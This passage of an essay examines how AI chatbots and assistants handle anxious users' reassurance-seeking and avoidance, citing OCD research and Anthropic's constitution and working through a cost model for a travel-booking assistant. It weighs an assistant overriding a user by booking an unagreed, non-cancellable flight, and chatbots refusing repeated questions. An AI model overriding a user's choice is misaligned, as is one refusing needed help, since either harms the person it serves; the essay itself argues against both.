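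Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the SPACE trial with chatbots. Golden and Aboujaoude propose that repeated conversations with chatbots reinforce avoidance, and Aboujaoude told CrisisTalk that he had seen this more and more among patients at Stanford's OCD clinic. But a clinic doesn't see the people whom a chatbot calmed down. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes one study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. In that study, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. As with families, people may rely on chatbots mainly because they are already anxious.

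### Reliance that people would endorse

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Anthropic also wants users to come back because Claude does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

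This standard resembles the view that a modeller should leave out what a person disowns. It is easy to apply to the posters who asked the forum how to stop, since they plainly don't endorse their reliance. It is harder to apply to a woman who asks for the sixth time whether a mole is cancerous, because she is unlikely to say she wishes she weren't asking. The poster whose spirals always ended would probably endorse the habit, even if it was prolonging the disorder.

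People with OCD may also value reassurance for good reasons. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 24 adults, some of whom were grateful for reassurance from an expert during a bad spell. One recalled a specialist telling them that a symptom didn't mean they were insane. The researchers note that OCD itself may have influenced these answers. But hearing a relevant fact once from an expert is quite different from hearing it every evening.

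A published standard also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out users' reassurance-seeking more often than the other models in Wang's test, but it did so in only 38% of replies. It told users what to conclude or do in 61%.

### When giving way is reasonable

Some fears are easy to live with. A man in Dublin is terrified of snakes, and his wife checks nature programmes before he watches them. Ireland has no wild snakes, he doesn't want to visit a zoo, and the checking takes her a few minutes a month. Treatment would probably work, but it would mean an unpleasant afternoon with a snake for almost no benefit. If both of them are happy with the arrangement, an adviser has no good reason to disturb it. The case for treatment would be stronger if he were offered a job in Queensland, where wild snakes are common.

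Other accommodations help people to face what they fear. Exposure therapists begin with something only mildly frightening, and MB's doctors offered her a mask instead of a needle. A friend can help the traveller to fly by sitting beside her on the aeroplane, whereas driving her to the station helps her to avoid flying. Some of the adults in the OCD interviews liked the idea of AI helping to write scripts for their exposure exercises, if a clinician supervised it.

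An adviser may also be wrong about who has a disorder. Psychiatrists once diagnosed gay men who wished to be straight, and an AI assistant that looks for OCD in people's messages would make many errors of its own. Barkhuff cites an estimate that 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 230 have OCD, and it detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag 184 people with OCD and about 489 without it:

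184 / (184 + 489) ≈ 27%.

Nearly three in four of the people it flagged would not have OCD. Some might be asking about a lump for the fifth time because it had grown. The assistant couldn't rely on users to tell it about a diagnosis either, because up to 75% of American cases are undiagnosed, according to a report Barkhuff cites.

### The cost of each error

Suppose the traveller's sister is having a birthday party and the cheap fares end tonight. The assistant doesn't know whether the traveller, if she thought about it calmly, would want to fly with some help or take the train as usual. It could give way by booking the train, or override her habit by booking a flight she can't cancel. It could also pay 40 euros extra for a refundable flight and ask her at the weekend.

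If she would have wanted to fly, booking the train costs her 580 euros in money and time. Suppose another year of avoiding flights also strengthens her fear, which adds 120 euros and brings the total to 700. If she would have wanted the train, the fixed flight costs her 1,400 euros, because she loses the fare, buys a late train ticket, worries for a week and stops trusting the assistant.

| What the assistant does | Cost if she would want to fly | Cost if she would want the train |
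|---|---|---|
| Books the train | 700 | 0 |
| Books a fixed flight | 0 | 1,400 |
| Books a refundable flight and asks | 40 | 40 |

Let q be the probability that she would want to fly. The expected cost of booking the train is 700q, and the expected cost of the fixed flight is 1,400(1 − q). If the assistant had to choose between those two, it should book the flight only when

700q > 1,400(1 − q),

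which means when q is above two thirds. The more harm overriding would do, the surer the assistant needs to be. Asking costs 40 euros whatever she wants, so it beats the train when q is above about 6% and beats the fixed flight when q is below about 97%. The assistant would have to be almost certain before either giving way or overriding made sense.

That result assumes that she gives the right answer. She might say "train" because she is frightened by the question, or "flight" to please her sister. If one answer in five is wrong and each wrong answer costs as much as the assistant's own error would have, the expected cost of asking is

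40 + 0.2 × [700q + 1,400(1 − q)].

Asking is now best only when q is between about 38% and 86%. Below that range, the assistant should book the train without asking her, and above it, the fixed flight. But she could still cancel the refundable flight if she changed her mind after a wrong answer, so the true range is probably wider.

The calculation also leaves out that booking a flight for someone who hasn't agreed to one wrongs her, even if she turns out to enjoy it. An assistant that takes this seriously should raise the 1,400 or rule out the fixed flight altogether. It could worry less about occasionally giving way. In the OCD review, patients whose families had accommodated them heavily did as well in treatment as the others, so one more train journey is unlikely to ruin her chances of recovery.

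The expected cost of giving way adds up over many trips. If the assistant books four trips a year for ten years, q is one half, and it gives way each time, the expected cost is 40 × 350, or 14,000 euros. A single conversation about how she would like to travel could avoid most of that. The assistant could also learn something by booking a refundable flight and seeing whether she keeps it, while booking the train teaches it nothing new.

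### Asking once, waiting, and leaving a way back

The assistant should ask the traveller about her travel in general, at a time when she is calm. Asking before every trip whether she is sure about the train would give her something new to worry about. The assistant might say that she has mentioned wanting to fly and offer to show her flights as well as trains from now on. If she says no, it should record the answer and not raise the subject again until something changes, such as a new job or a treatment she hasn't heard of.

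Waiting makes sense when someone is panicking and a short delay does no harm. The traveller could agree in advance that if she asks to cancel a flight from the departure gate, the assistant will first ring her sister and wait ten minutes. If she still wants to go home, it should cancel the flight and find her a train. This gives her calm decision a little more weight without forcing her to fly.

A person with OCD could make a similar agreement with a chatbot. The chatbot would answer each health question once, as accurately as it could. If the person asked again, it would say that they had already discussed the question and ask whether anything had changed. If a lump had grown, for example, it would give a fresh answer. Otherwise, it would remind the person what they had wanted when they set the rule.

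Without such an agreement, a chatbot has to guess. Barkhuff suggests that developers could have chatbots decline questions that a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. For most worries, a chatbot could do this gently by giving the facts once and then discussing what the person might do with the next hour. But a rule that always ended in refusal would be dangerous. One of the posters hated AI but had asked it for reassurance because they were afraid they would hurt themselves otherwise. Someone in that state immediately needs an answer and a way to reach another person, even if the answer also feeds a compulsion.
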